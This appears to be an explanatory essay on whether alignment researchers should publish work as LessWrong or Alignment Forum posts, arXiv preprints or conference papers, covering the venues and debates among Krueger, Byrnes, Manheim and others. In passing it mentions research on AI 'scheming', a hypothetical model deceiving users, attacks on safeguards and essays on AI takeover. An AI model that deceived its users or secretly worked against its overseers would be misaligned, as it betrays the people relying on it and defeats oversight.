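# Publishing alignment research both as a forum post and as a formal paper

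## Forum posts, preprints and workshop papers

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, often publish the same result both as a forum post and as a formal paper. This is called dual publishing. The post goes on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that share a database, and the paper is a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. Scholars on fellowships such as MATS, which are mentored research programmes lasting several months, do this more than most.

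Dual submission means sending the same paper to two archival venues at once, which most conferences forbid. A venue is archival if acceptance there counts as final publication, so an author who posts a result on LessWrong and sends the paper to one conference is not dual-submitting. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, follows the usual rule. Its policy in *An alignment journal features and policies* bars authors from publishing the same work in another journal or conference but encourages them to post preprints.

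### What each form involves

A forum post is an article on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. An established user's post appears immediately, without review, and readers then vote and comment on it. LessWrong's moderators review each new user's first post or comment. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the site's lead moderator warns that moderators set a particularly high bar for newcomers who write about AI and may reject a contribution.

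The Alignment Forum is even more selective. In 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post there directly, according to the site's Q&A, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Non-members submit posts for approval, and the site promises a decision within three days. Meanwhile, anyone can read and comment on the post at LessWrong, so the wait matters little. Authors can edit their posts at any time. Other researchers cite a post by its web address and find it through votes, topic tags and links from other posts.

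A linkpost is a short forum post that summarises a paper on another site and links to it. The same moderators handle it as they do other forum posts. Its main use is to give the paper a comment section, which arXiv does not have. To respond on arXiv itself, a reader has to submit a formal comment as a separate document. Under *Submission Version Availability*, the comment and the authors' reply each get their own identifier, and any further exchange has to happen through new versions of those two documents, so few people would argue over a half-finished idea that way.

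A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. Machine learning preprints nearly always appear on arXiv, a free public server. Cornell University housed arXiv for 25 years, and it became an independent nonprofit in July 2026, as arXiv announced in its *latest news*. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is a scholarly article of a type arXiv accepts. They do not peer-review the argument or send the author comments on it. A new author also needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same subject area.

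arXiv posts papers quickly when nothing goes wrong. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted on a Tuesday morning, Eastern time, appears at 20:00 that evening, and one submitted on a Friday morning appears on Sunday. Moderators can put a paper on hold, however. Most holds end within 48 hours, according to arXiv's help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*, but papers in the Computers and Society category, where much conceptual writing about AI goes, sometimes wait for weeks.

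Authors can revise a preprint but cannot remove it. Each revision becomes a numbered version under the same identifier, and earlier versions stay public and citable. A paper can therefore keep one identifier from first draft to published article. Readers find preprints through arXiv's daily mailings and academic search engines, and cite them by identifier, as they would any other paper.

A workshop paper is a short paper for a meeting on a narrow subject, usually a day long and attached to a large conference. Reviewers read it less closely than a conference paper and usually decide within weeks. Most machine-learning workshops are non-archival, so acceptance does not count as final publication and the authors can submit an expanded version elsewhere. Workshops therefore suit results that are interesting but unfinished. The paper appears on the workshop's web page, but people often cite the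 arXiv copy instead.

Conference papers carry the most weight in machine learning, where conferences fill the role that journals do in most sciences. The three best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each with one main deadline a year. Several reviewers read each paper under double-blind review, meaning authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. The authors respond to the reviews, and the decision usually comes three or four months after the deadline. Authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference, so a paper accepted on the second attempt may be most of a year old by then. The version in the proceedings doesn't change after publication, and later corrections go into the arXiv copy.

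Peer review at a journal has no fixed deadline. Reviewers can ask for changes and then read the paper again, sometimes more than once, so the process can take from a few months to well over a year. Alignment researchers who wanted to publish in a journal have mostly had to use one that serves a broader field. The founders of the Alignment Journal are trying to change that. In *An Alignment Journal*, they say they want work that deserves "a more rigorous assessment than a blog post" but would struggle at a machine-learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a score on a well-known benchmark. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish a reviewer's guide with each accepted paper, covering the paper's intended readers, main contribution and caveats. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, in September 2026 the editors were inviting selected authors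 to submit and hoped to open submissions to everyone in October.

### Four orders of release

Authors put these forms together in four usual orders. The choice depends mostly on when they want criticism and from whom.

Many authors post first and write the paper later, so that they get comments while the work can still change. A commenter may spot a flaw within days that a referee would find only months after the submission deadline. The author also finds out whether anyone is interested before doing the rewriting, citations, figures, typesetting and submission that a paper requires. Scott Garrabrant's forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise for it, became an arXiv paper this way, with David Manheim as co-author. The main risk is that the author moves on to the next project and never writes the paper. A minor drawback is that arXiv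 does not back-date identifiers, so although the post keeps its own public date, a reader who looks only at arXiv will take the idea to be as old as the preprint.

Releasing both versions on the same day suits finished work with two audiences. The forum post gives a plain account with room for speculation about what the result means for safety, while the paper gives machine-learning readers the methods and related work. Because arXiv assigns an identifier only when it announces the paper, an author who wants a working link in the forum post has to wait for the evening announcement, which will be delayed if a moderator puts the paper on hold.

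People who planned to write a paper from the start, including most academics and many laboratory teams, normally publish the paper first and a linkpost afterwards. The linkpost takes little extra work because the writing is already done. It brings in forum readers, but their objections arrive after the paper is written. The authors can still fix an error in the next arXiv version, but they will probably have to wait until their next project to address an objection to the whole design of an experiment.

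Some work appears only as a forum post. This suits early results, replies to other posts, and arguments whose whole audience is already on the forum. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", which the Alignment Forum lists among its top-voted posts, became well known as a forum post. Purely argumentative work also has fewer other outlets than it once did. As arXiv explained in *Attention Authors* (2025), since October 2025 its computer science section has taken position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. An author can no longer count on turning an argumentative post into a quick preprint before submitting it to a conference.

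Hardly anyone objects to a linkpost for a finished paper. People disagree about whether to turn an existing post into a paper, because that would take real work and the intended readers may already have seen the post.

### Why the question comes up in alignment

Researchers in most sciences take it for granted that they will write a paper, but part of the alignment field grew up on web forums outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community site for readers of the posts about human reasoning that he had spent two years writing on a shared blog. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, he also hoped that better reasoning would help people think about AI, which few researchers then regarded as a danger. According to Pablo's (2022) short history of the Alignment Forum, a more technical site called the Agent Foundations Forum followed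 in about 2015, and the Alignment Forum replaced it on 29 October 2018.

In a 2021 Q&A, the people behind the Alignment Forum granted that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking to each other. But they argued that a well-designed forum now had better prospects because it publishes immediately, makes work easy to share, and lets many readers rate its quality, which they described as a form of peer review. By then, several hundred researchers had written roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments there. For researchers whose colleagues were all on the site, a post already counted as publication, so they needed a reason to write a paper as well.

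Much of the audience that alignment researchers hope to influence is outside the alignment forums. The people who design and train large models mostly learned their trade from machine-learning papers and still follow the field through arXiv and the main conferences. David Krueger, an academic working on AI safety, has described three communities: academia, the industry laboratories that build large models, and the rest, of which LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the effective altruism movement are large parts. He was unsure where to put newer research organisations such as Conjecture and Redwood Research, and provisionally counted them with the rest. He aimed his complaint about unpublished work at this last group, whose members could manage without papers because they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to.

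Krueger's division is one researcher's rough sketch, and the groups overlap. The Alignment Forum's members, by its own account, include researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI, an academic centre in Berkeley. The division describes publishing habits better than individual people. A doctoral student with no connection to the forums looks for new work in arXiv listings and conference proceedings and may never hear of a post that was widely read on LessWrong, and a forum regular may miss a conference paper that nobody has linked on the forums.

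Opinion on the forums has shifted somewhat since 2021. The Alignment Journal's founders announced their project on LessWrong, and they argue in *An Alignment Journal* that forums and preprint servers are faster than formal venues but generally sacrifice "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". They add that fashion and hype can draw readers away from deserving work, which challenges the idea that votes and comments can replace referees. Both sides had an interest in their conclusions, since the founders are launching a journal and the people who argued the opposite in 2021 ran a forum.

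Researchers who favour the formal version think that writing to academic standards and answering reviewers improves the work, or that the paper reaches important readers who would never have read the post. Sceptics reply that the forum already supplies good criticism and the right readers, and that the paper mostly brings credit, in the form of citations and a better chance at the next job or grant.

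## The case for turning posts into papers

In August 2022 Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum should also be on arXiv. His main reason was that more people would find them. Papers on arXiv show up in Google Scholar, which many academics use to look for literature, and arXiv newsletters and recommendation sites reach people who weren't looking for the paper. Search results also show how many citations a paper has. People are more inclined to read a paper that others have cited, and some of them then cite it themselves, so early citations can lead to more. Brauner hoped that some of the extra readers would build on the work or send useful criticism from outside the established alignment community.

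Brauner listed two smaller benefits. A preprint establishes who had an idea first. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that someone could slightly extend an idea published only on a forum and claim all of it, because academics might not count the post as a prior contribution. A preprint is also easier to cite. An author writing for a machine-learning conference looks more credible citing arXiv than LessWrong, and people who write Wikipedia articles about alignment have the same difficulty citing forum posts. A commenter on a related post later went further and said that many concepts from these communities cannot have a Wikipedia article at all, only because no academic publication has covered them.

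The best support for the search argument came from a commenter who had written evidence summaries for decision makers in industry and government as a research consultant. Those summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication repositories did not index. This is one person's account of one kind of reader, but making a forum post better would not get it past that filter.

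Brauner thought most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv, and that a preprint helps most when the intended audience extends beyond the site's readers. His examples were mainly long reports and finished experiments. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI had reached arXiv more than a year after it first came out. Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might arrive was not there, and Brauner thought it should be. He also admired Cotra's essay on how AI could take over, but he wasn't convinced it fitted arXiv and suggested a magazine such as *MIT Technology Review*.

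Other supporters also wanted a minimum standard. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who works on safety, wanted the forums' very best work on arXiv, but suggested as a rule of thumb that a post that took less than 300 hours of labour probably shouldn't go there. David Manheim strongly agreed with Brauner in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments. He gave three examples of forum work he had put on arXiv, including the paper on Goodhart's law, which he considers clearly worthwhile. He estimated that the original post itself took well under 300 hours, but that the thinking and conversations leading up to it took far more than that, so whether it meets Hendrycks's rule depends on what counts as labour. Manheim also regretted one of his preprints, which never appeared on the forum. He had researched it poorly, and work by Paul Christiano and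 others had already superseded it.

Hans Waschke-Wischedag (2023), in *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He told authors who publish only on a few websites that they were "actively excluding most researchers" from noticing their work. He also thought policy-makers listen to people with academic publications, so an author who wants to change policy should not rely on a blog. He answered the complaint that journals are slow and expensive by arguing that a preprint avoids most of the trouble.

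Some of Brauner's readers objected that a typical paper has far fewer readers than a typical forum post. An academic in the thread thought this was the wrong comparison, since an author can write the paper and also linkpost it on the forum. If the leading expert on a subject reads the work, that one person may also give the author better criticism than a great many forum users who only half follow it. This is a stronger argument than Brauner's appeal to extra readers, because it holds even if the paper adds very few. But it depends on the expert reading the paper, which listing it on arXiv doesn't guarantee.

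### The people an author doesn't know

Krueger made a more combative case in "Publish or Perish", a short note he posted on LessWrong on 18 March 2023. It is a stylised account of a few conversations he had the year before with safety researchers outside academia.

Krueger begins by telling the researchers to write up their work properly and try to publish it in machine-learning venues. They answer that this sounds like a lot of work, and that they already work with everyone they want to talk to. He asks about the people they don't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and adds that machine-learning researchers have become more interested in safety as AI systems have improved. The researchers accept this but say they don't know how to write machine-learning papers. He tells them to learn, or to hire someone who can help. They half agree, then admit that none of them has the time,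 energy or motivation. Krueger concludes that they have an incentive problem, and that their funding should depend on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and assess.

The second step matters most. A group whose members talk only to each other can't easily notice what it loses, because outsiders who could have corrected or extended the work never hear of it and so never complain. The group's sense that it is talking to everyone who matters is therefore weak evidence that it is. One self-described outsider commented that forum users were discussing "semiotic physics" as though nobody had tried it before. The commenter understood the term to mean using complex dynamics to explain language models, said that others had already tried this, and saw no sign that the group meant to share its work outside the forum.

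Still, Krueger wrote both sides of the dialogue, and the other speaker concedes rather quickly. He doesn't name a project that gained an important collaborator through a paper, or one that suffered for lack of one. He gives good reason to suspect a loss but no idea of its size.

The funding proposal drew more resistance. One commenter pointed out that funders can get researchers to do almost anything by paying only for that, so the question is whether papers are worth more than what the researchers would otherwise have done. The commenter also noted that thousands of academics already have to produce legible outputs to keep their funding, and asked what another dozen would change. Krueger replied that nobody was funding those academics to produce the right kinds of outputs. That answers the second objection but not the first. If alignment researchers are valuable because they work on problems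 that academics neglect, a funder should worry that the rule could push these researchers towards problems that make easy papers.

### Whether outsiders can read the posts

Supporters of papers also say that forum posts are hard for outsiders to follow. In the comments on "Publish or Perish", a researcher with an academic background who now works in mainstream machine learning agreed that academic writing has serious faults, and said that authors often write to impress a reviewer instead of explaining plainly what they achieved. But the researcher often found LessWrong research harder to understand than papers, and had heard the same from machine learning colleagues who did not know the safety literature well.

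Another commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning and described two reactions. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the article had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to judge it or even call it wrong. They felt that making it useful would take a lot of work, and saw no reason to do that work for the author.

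Krueger added a note to his post in response to people who described academic standards as hoops to jump through. He agreed in part, but thought this description missed the standards' value to academics. One of his supporters explained some of that value, saying that writers who follow the conventions have to state their main claims clearly, and formally where possible. The supporter added that comparison with earlier work lets later researchers see what is new and build on it, though machine-learning authors often do this badly too.

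These reports come from a handful of people who chose to comment under a post they mostly agreed with. None of them compared the same result in both forms, so part of the difficulty may lie in the ideas, which would be just as unfamiliar in a paper. Forum authors could also remove some of the difficulty without writing a paper. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who disagreed with Krueger, pointed out that anyone who can write a machine-learning paper can just as well write a blog post without the safety jargon. Clearer prose is less likely to win over readers who assume that an unknown author is unknown for a reason, because they may never start reading.

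### Why researchers don't write the papers

After the dialogue, Krueger offered an explanation that he called cynical. A researcher who doesn't publish has a "moat", a barrier against competitors. People who want to work in the area have to talk to the researcher, who becomes a gatekeeper. The researcher also avoids the risk that someone with more skill or experience will show that the work is poor, or make it obsolete by doing it better.

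Several commenters rejected this. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link and read a forum post for free, without talking to its author. The same commenter thought that if anything has a moat, it is the academic journals, with their paywalls and cryptic writing. Another objection was that an author who publishes only on LessWrong is more exposed to competitors, who can take the idea and collect the academic credit.

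Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought the researchers meant what they said: they had weighed the effort of academic formatting and decided it wasn't worthwhile. He thought they were either right about the effort or exaggerated it because academic writing and publishing are boring and frustrating. He considered both possibilities much more plausible than the moat explanation.

Krueger answered that he was not necessarily accusing anyone of trying to build a moat, even subconsciously. He was claiming that researchers who don't write for outsiders avoid competition, whatever their reasons, and that more competition would give them more incentive to write for academics, or at least to write more clearly. Kokotajlo replied that the original note certainly sounded like a claim about subconscious motives. It does read that way, since a footnote mentions incentives that may drive behaviour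 subconsciously.

The revised claim is easier to defend, but it fits forum posts badly, because an author who wanted protection from competitors would do better to post nothing. The claim fits unpublished work much better. Krueger has complained about that too, saying in another comment that a lot of work never becomes public and that what does come out is often a Google document of about 100 pages. Anyone who wants to know what a group working this way has found may have to ask. For a researcher who already posts results openly, Kokotajlo's explanation is simpler and assumes no hidden benefit from obscurity.

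Others blamed the culture of the forums. Waschke-Wischedag speculated that some authors skip journals to show that they don't need them. He quoted one who published on a personal website partly because he was "in a position to not care" about journals. Manheim thought many people in AI safety had copied Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had good reasons for staying out of academia, without asking whether those reasons applied to their own work.

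Nobody in these discussions tested any of the explanations, which call for different remedies. If tedium is the obstacle, someone can pay an assistant to do the typesetting. That would do little to persuade an author who avoids papers because respected people on the forum avoid them.

Kokotajlo was defending the researchers' honesty, not their decision. He agreed with Krueger that more LessWrong authors should make their work publishable, and that more should get it published. He said the plan had always been to do the research first and communicate it to the world when the time was right, but he thought they had now run out of time.

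### Publication as a public good

Manheim made the most general argument for writing papers, in reply to Byrnes, who had said that the time a paper takes might well be worth more to a particular author than the paper. Manheim called this "the wrong calculation". He argued that publication is a public good, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. The effort of writing a paper therefore outweighs the benefit to its author far more often than it outweighs the total benefit to everyone else, so authors who consider only their own benefit will all err toward publishing too little.

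Let *c* be what an author gives up to write a paper, *b* what the author gains from it, and *B* what everyone else gains. A self-interested author writes the paper when *b* > *c*, but the paper is worth writing overall when *b* + *B* > *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *B*, a paper worth writing goes unwritten, and Manheim thinks the field is losing such papers.

Suppose a paper would take 100 hours to write and the author values the credit at 40 hours, so the author doesn't write it. If the paper would have saved other researchers 200 hours, that decision was bad for the field. If it would have saved them only 30, the total benefit would have been 70 hours and the author was right to decline, although for a selfish reason. The argument shows that private and social value differ, but not that the social value exceeds the time spent writing. That depends on the size of *B*, which Manheim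 doesn't estimate beyond saying that, in his experience, the trade is often worthwhile.

For dual publishing, *B* is also smaller than it first looks. Anyone can already read the forum post for free, so *B* includes only what the paper adds, which is the benefit to readers who would have missed the post and any gain from a clearer or more citable text.

An alignment researcher who spends 100 hours on a paper can't spend them on the next piece of research, which would have been a public good too. If that research would have been worth *R* to other people, the paper is worth writing only if *b* + *B* > *c* + *R*. Self-interested authors write too few papers if *B* is larger than *R*, and too many if *R* is larger. Manheim's argument assumes that *B* is larger. That is plausible for a finished result that the right people haven't seen, but much less plausible for a minor result by someone who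 is about to find something better.

The private reward also varies. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood et al., 2025) describes a system in which, for many researchers, spreading research has become entangled with an academic "prestige economy" that rewards prestigious publications and citation counts. Someone whose job depends on papers may have a *b* large enough to justify writing one that hardly anybody needs. An independent researcher whose funder never asks for papers has a much smaller *b*, so Manheim's argument applies better to the forum authors Krueger was addressing than to most academics.

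It also assumes that these authors think mainly of themselves. When Manheim asked for whom turning posts into papers wasn't worth it, Kokotajlo replied that they meant for the world, though some of them might be more self-focused. An author who already tries to weigh the benefit to everyone isn't making the mistake Manheim describes. Such an author may still underestimate how many outsiders would use the paper, but better evidence about readers would correct that without a change in incentives.

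If Manheim is right, the usual economic remedy is a subsidy. Krueger's funding rule works like an untargeted one, raising *b* for every paper, including those that benefit nobody but their authors. Several people in the two LessWrong discussions preferred to lower *c* by having someone find suitable posts, get the authors' permission, turn the posts into papers and submit them. That person would get faster with practice and could choose posts for their value to outsiders. Brauner similarly suggested that busy researchers outsource much of the work. Outsourcing looks like a better first step than Krueger's rule, since a funder could try it on a few posts without changing what anyone chooses to research. It would not work for posts that need substantial rewriting, because only someone who understands the research can do that.

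### Learning to write a paper

Manheim had another worry, which applies especially to people early in their careers. Many forum authors have never written a peer-reviewed paper, and he thought they weren't really weighing the costs against the benefits, because they lacked the skills to move to academic outlets even if they wanted to. He advised them to go through the process at least once. He also said that new researchers without a doctorate have trouble being taken seriously unless they have some record that outsiders can check.

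Another of his reasons was that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work repeats something already published or isn't thought through. Manheim writes regularly for both kinds of outlet and says that writing for review forces him to think more clearly. He also thought that many forum posts were below standard even for forum readers, and that writing them more clearly would make them much easier to adapt later for machine-learning readers.

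An author who has never tried to write a paper can only guess how much work it takes and how much it would help. People who write papers regularly can also misjudge this, because they have already learned how, and those who found the process useless have mostly stopped. Manheim conceded in a footnote that he might be underestimating how much effort it takes a beginner to learn, though he thought mentoring from experienced colleagues could reduce it a good deal. Writing one paper with such help is a fairly easy way for a new researcher to find out whether the process is worthwhile. He recommended that most authors start with arXiv, which brings many of the benefits of publication without the work of peer review, though with less feedback. They could then submit the same paper to a journal, read the reviews, and decide whether to finish the process.

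Looking back on Krueger's post about two years later, Manheim still thought the community was neglecting the post's message. But he saw significant movement towards academic publishing, and credited the post with marking a change in what the community valued. Manheim himself used a LessWrong linkpost in July 2025 to share an arXiv paper on human oversight of AI.

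## The case for leaving work on the forum

Steven Byrnes, who disagreed with Krueger about jargon, gave the fullest defence of leaving work on the forum. When he commented on "Publish or Perish", he had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He had no immediate plans to write one and called the decision "not even a close call".

Byrnes defended his own choice but didn't recommend it to everyone. He accepted that the researchers Krueger had talked to might have done better to write papers, since he didn't know their projects. But Krueger wanted funders to push everyone towards papers, which makes sense only if nearly everyone writes too few, and Byrnes wasn't convinced of that.

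### What a conference paper displaces

Byrnes distinguished three uses for an alignment researcher's time, namely working out answers, explaining them to people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, and explaining them to machine-learning researchers in general. He strongly supported some outreach to machine-learning researchers, but leaned towards thinking alignment researchers already did slightly too much of it. Academics who worry about the risk, such as Krueger and the researchers at CHAI, do this outreach all the time and will continue whatever everyone else does. Good ideas from the forum can spread through them, or through outsiders who get interested enough to learn the vocabulary.

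More outreach would mean less research. Byrnes thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would cut the amount of research and informed discussion they got done by at least half. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving their models with other modellers, in whatever jargon suits them, while plenty of other people write the popular books.

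His estimate implies that papers have to add a lot of value to justify the time they take. Suppose a researcher who only writes posts finishes *n* projects a year, each worth *v* to the field. If papers take up a fraction *f* of the researcher's time, the number of projects falls to (1 − *f*)*n*, so the papers are worthwhile only if they raise the value of each project to at least *v*/(1 − *f*). When *f* is one half, as Byrnes feared, each paper has to double the value of a result that was already free to read. When *f* is one tenth, a gain of about 11% is enough.

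Few papers could double the value of a public result, but a decent one might well add 11%, so whether a paper is worth writing depends heavily on *f*, which Byrnes didn't measure. He was talking about conference papers, and he thought that putting a paper on arXiv without peer review, which takes much less time, was sometimes a great choice. Manheim tells most authors to start with arXiv too, so the two disagree mainly about whether to go through peer review afterwards.

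The calculation assumes that the researcher works on the same problems either way. Byrnes expected a much bigger loss when aiming for a conference changes what someone studies. People who want more formal publication share some of this concern. The founders of *An Alignment Journal* think machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term conceptual understanding. An author who expects such reviewers has a reason to drop a conceptual question or add an experiment it doesn't need.

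Byrnes also thought researchers already have too much incentive to produce visible signs of progress, which bring grants, jobs and status whether or not the progress is real. Academics complain about colleagues who exaggerate their results, chase fashionable topics and split one finding across several papers. Manheim agreed about the incentive but replied that a researcher without referees can easily mistake duplicated or half-finished work for progress.

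Six years earlier, the programmer Wei Dai had made a related argument in the comments on his own post, *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017). Another user had suggested that academic credibility could help motivate people to work on AI risk. Dai answered that a community should reward a paper only if it leads to something useful, but that this is hard to check, while counting papers and citations is easy. He expected any reward for papers to end up depending on those counts. He also pointed out that the people who designed academia's incentives hadn't intended the results either, and that a community that moved close to academic culture might not be able to leave it.

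Dai therefore opposed making academic publication a condition of funding. He wanted several research institutions with different cultures, so they would not all have the same blind spots. This is a good argument against a universal rule, but it is much less useful to an individual author. If most of an author's colleagues publish only on the forum, variety is a reason to write a paper.

### Reaching outsiders without papers

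Krueger's best argument was about experts whom forum authors don't know. Byrnes answered it from his experience with neuroscientists, whom he needs to reach because he studies what how the brain works implies for AI. He writes some posts for them, starting from the background assumptions they are likely to have and avoiding other fields' jargon. When a post discusses a particular neuroscientist's work, he sometimes cold-emails that person for comments before publishing it. He also emails authors with questions about their papers, and looks for excuses to contact the few whose work bears most directly on AI.

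Byrnes was fairly confident that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than would have if he had put the same time into peer-reviewed papers, though this was only his impression and he gave no count. He had met authors who told him he might be the first person to read their paper closely, apart from their collaborators and the referees. His anecdote is a reason not to assume that a published paper has readers. A personal email about someone's own work probably gets their attention better than an arXiv listing.

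Manheim replied that Byrnes was "very unusually proactive", and that the typical member of the community would be far better off engaging with outsiders as he does. He thought that engaging with outsiders without peer-reviewed work was fine but unusual, and in many ways harder than publishing. He added that Byrnes, unlike many others, has a PhD as a credential. Byrnes trained as a physicist, according to his LessWrong profile. A 23-year-old on a first fellowship who sent the same emails would probably get fewer replies. Byrnes's method can replace papers only for people who are willing to write to strangers and have something that gives those strangers a reason to answer.

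Commenters under Krueger's post also discussed Robin Hanson, an economist with about 100 academic publications, two big books and some 3,000 blog posts. One thought the blog posts were obviously his largest contribution, and doubted that one in a hundred of the people he had strongly influenced could name his first article on prediction markets. But Hanson himself has argued that amateurs tend to lose their early lead because they rely on informal conversation and on agreement within a small group of enthusiasts. His career is good evidence that posts can spread ideas widely, but because he also does formal academic work, it is weaker evidence that an author can do without the discipline such work imposes.

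Some people would prefer alignment research to circulate less, because companies can use it to build more capable systems. They often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that helped OpenAI turn text predictors into a useful product. In a LessWrong discussion of whether to publish at all, one commenter responded with a rough calculation. If more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing and their own work slowed by half, the loss would be much larger. The commenter assumed the slowdown would be that large, and the calculation fails if safety research is unusually useful to companies. But companies can read forum posts too, so the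 worry is a weak reason to choose a post over a paper, and an author who thinks a result is dangerous shouldn't publish it in either place.

### Comments as peer review

When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its founders expected it to provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a journal or conference.

Dai had described how this could work a year earlier. On a site like LessWrong, every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, and only one of them has to notice a promising post and comment on it for others to take a look. Readers from other fields can go by the votes and comments. Criticism is public, so careless critics damage their own reputations, a risk anonymous referees don't face. A neuroscientist who had moved from journals to LessWrong commented on Krueger's post that experts discuss journal articles in private, so most readers never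 learn what they thought, whereas anyone can read the discussion of a post.

Dai was mainly describing a way to find good work among bad, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a particular post carefully. One of his commenters had published an article that two anonymous reviewers greatly improved by finding important flaws. The reviewers each had to work through a set of questions and write a couple of pages, and the commenter suspected that online readers might have ignored the article.

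The founders of *An Alignment Journal* likewise describe informal feedback as "extremely uneven and illegible", and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Byrnes's three latest posts on his profile, from July and August 2026, drew between 16 and 48 comments each. But he has more than 31,000 karma, the site's running score of votes, and a newcomer can't expect the same attention. The number of comments on his posts also doesn't show how many commenters checked the argument.

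Commenters may also share the author's assumptions. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who comes from machine learning, once listed assumptions he associated with the forums' usual viewpoint, including a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and a preference for exact solutions over ones that tolerate errors. In 2019, he looked through roughly the twenty most recent posts on the Alignment Forum and judged that every one came from this viewpoint, leaving aside newsletters and a retrospective. He thought there was a fairly high chance that he wouldn't find such readers' criticism of his own work useful, though he would still feel obliged to answer it. The forum has published a great deal of machine-learning research since 2019.

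Shah still had doubts in a later LessWrong discussion, *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*. He thought forum commenters weren't very good at engaging with the details of posts, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of papers. He expected a review process there to revive old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing.

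In the same discussion, the machine-learning researcher Seb Farquhar thought it unlikely that alignment researchers already get enough criticism from the forum and from peers they send drafts to. Criticism from someone who thinks differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so authors will ask for less of it than they need.

Readers with the same background can also miss the same earlier work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They said newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Voters can't correct that if they haven't read the earlier papers either.

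These weaknesses don't show that a conference would do better than the forum. Farquhar, who favours more review, says existing venues have few reviewers who know alignment well, so the reviews are poor and dwell on distractions. Adam Shimi, who proposed an alignment journal several years before the present one, assumed that most conference reviewers ignored the broader safety questions and looked only at short-term relevance to machine learning. A conference reviewer may know the earlier literature that forum readers missed but still misunderstand why the author asked the question.

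Formal papers can be insular too. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about groupthink in research on "scheming", when an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. They complain that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community wrote most of the papers. The worry persisted even though these authors were already writing formal papers.

Shimi thought that for much conceptual work, the only real peer review happened in private Google documents, where authors asked knowledgeable colleagues to comment on a draft. Shah said that he gave authors feedback privately, and that making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. These private comments may be better than a conference review, but they are available mainly to people who already know the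 right colleagues, and later readers can't see them. Shimi, Collman and Perret tried to make some of this process public in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* by reviewing forum posts themselves, to find out what peer review for alignment might look like.

A well-connected author can reasonably think that comments on a draft and then on the forum post are better than three conference reviews. An author without connections may get almost no feedback on the forum, so even a few pages from uninterested referees might be more useful to them.

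### How quickly results go out of date

Even supporters of papers agree that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Farquhar said that authors consider four months a good turnaround.

ICML 2026 is a typical case. Full papers were due at the end of January, decisions came at the end of April, and the conference opened in Seoul in early July. An author who met the deadline waited about 13 weeks for a decision and about 23 weeks to present the work. If, for illustration, a new model became the best one every seven weeks, the best model would change at least three times between the deadline and the conference.

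| Stage at ICML 2026 | Weeks since the deadline | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deadline for full papers | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | about 13 | almost 2 |
| Conference | about 23 | just over 3 |

At that pace, two other models would probably have overtaken January's best model by the time a conference decided on a paper about it, and three or more by the time of the talk. If each lead lasted 14 weeks instead, there would probably be only one new leader by the decision, and one or two by the talk. But the experiments also took time before the deadline, and a rejected author has to start the wait again at another conference.

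Measurements of particular models go out of date fastest. A finding that the current leading model deceives its users in 12% of test conversations is most useful to people deciding how to use that model now. The same is true of a working attack on its safeguards, or a claim that no model can yet do some dangerous task. A newer model may change the answer within months. The old figure still has some value as a point on a trend, but it can't be relied on to describe current systems.

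A method for detecting deception lasts longer, because other researchers can apply it to the next model, though they need to check that it still works. Proofs, definitions and most conceptual arguments don't depend on which model is most capable. Garrabrant's classification of the ways measures fail is just as correct after five months, and so is much of Byrnes's work on the brain. Byrnes objected to the hours that a paper takes, not to the wait for a decision.

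A preprint removes most of the delay for readers. An author can put a paper on arXiv on the day of the conference deadline, and the public will usually have it within days. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Sceptics can also argue from this that a conference does less to spread work everyone has already read, and mainly offers reviews, a formal record of acceptance and a chance to meet people.

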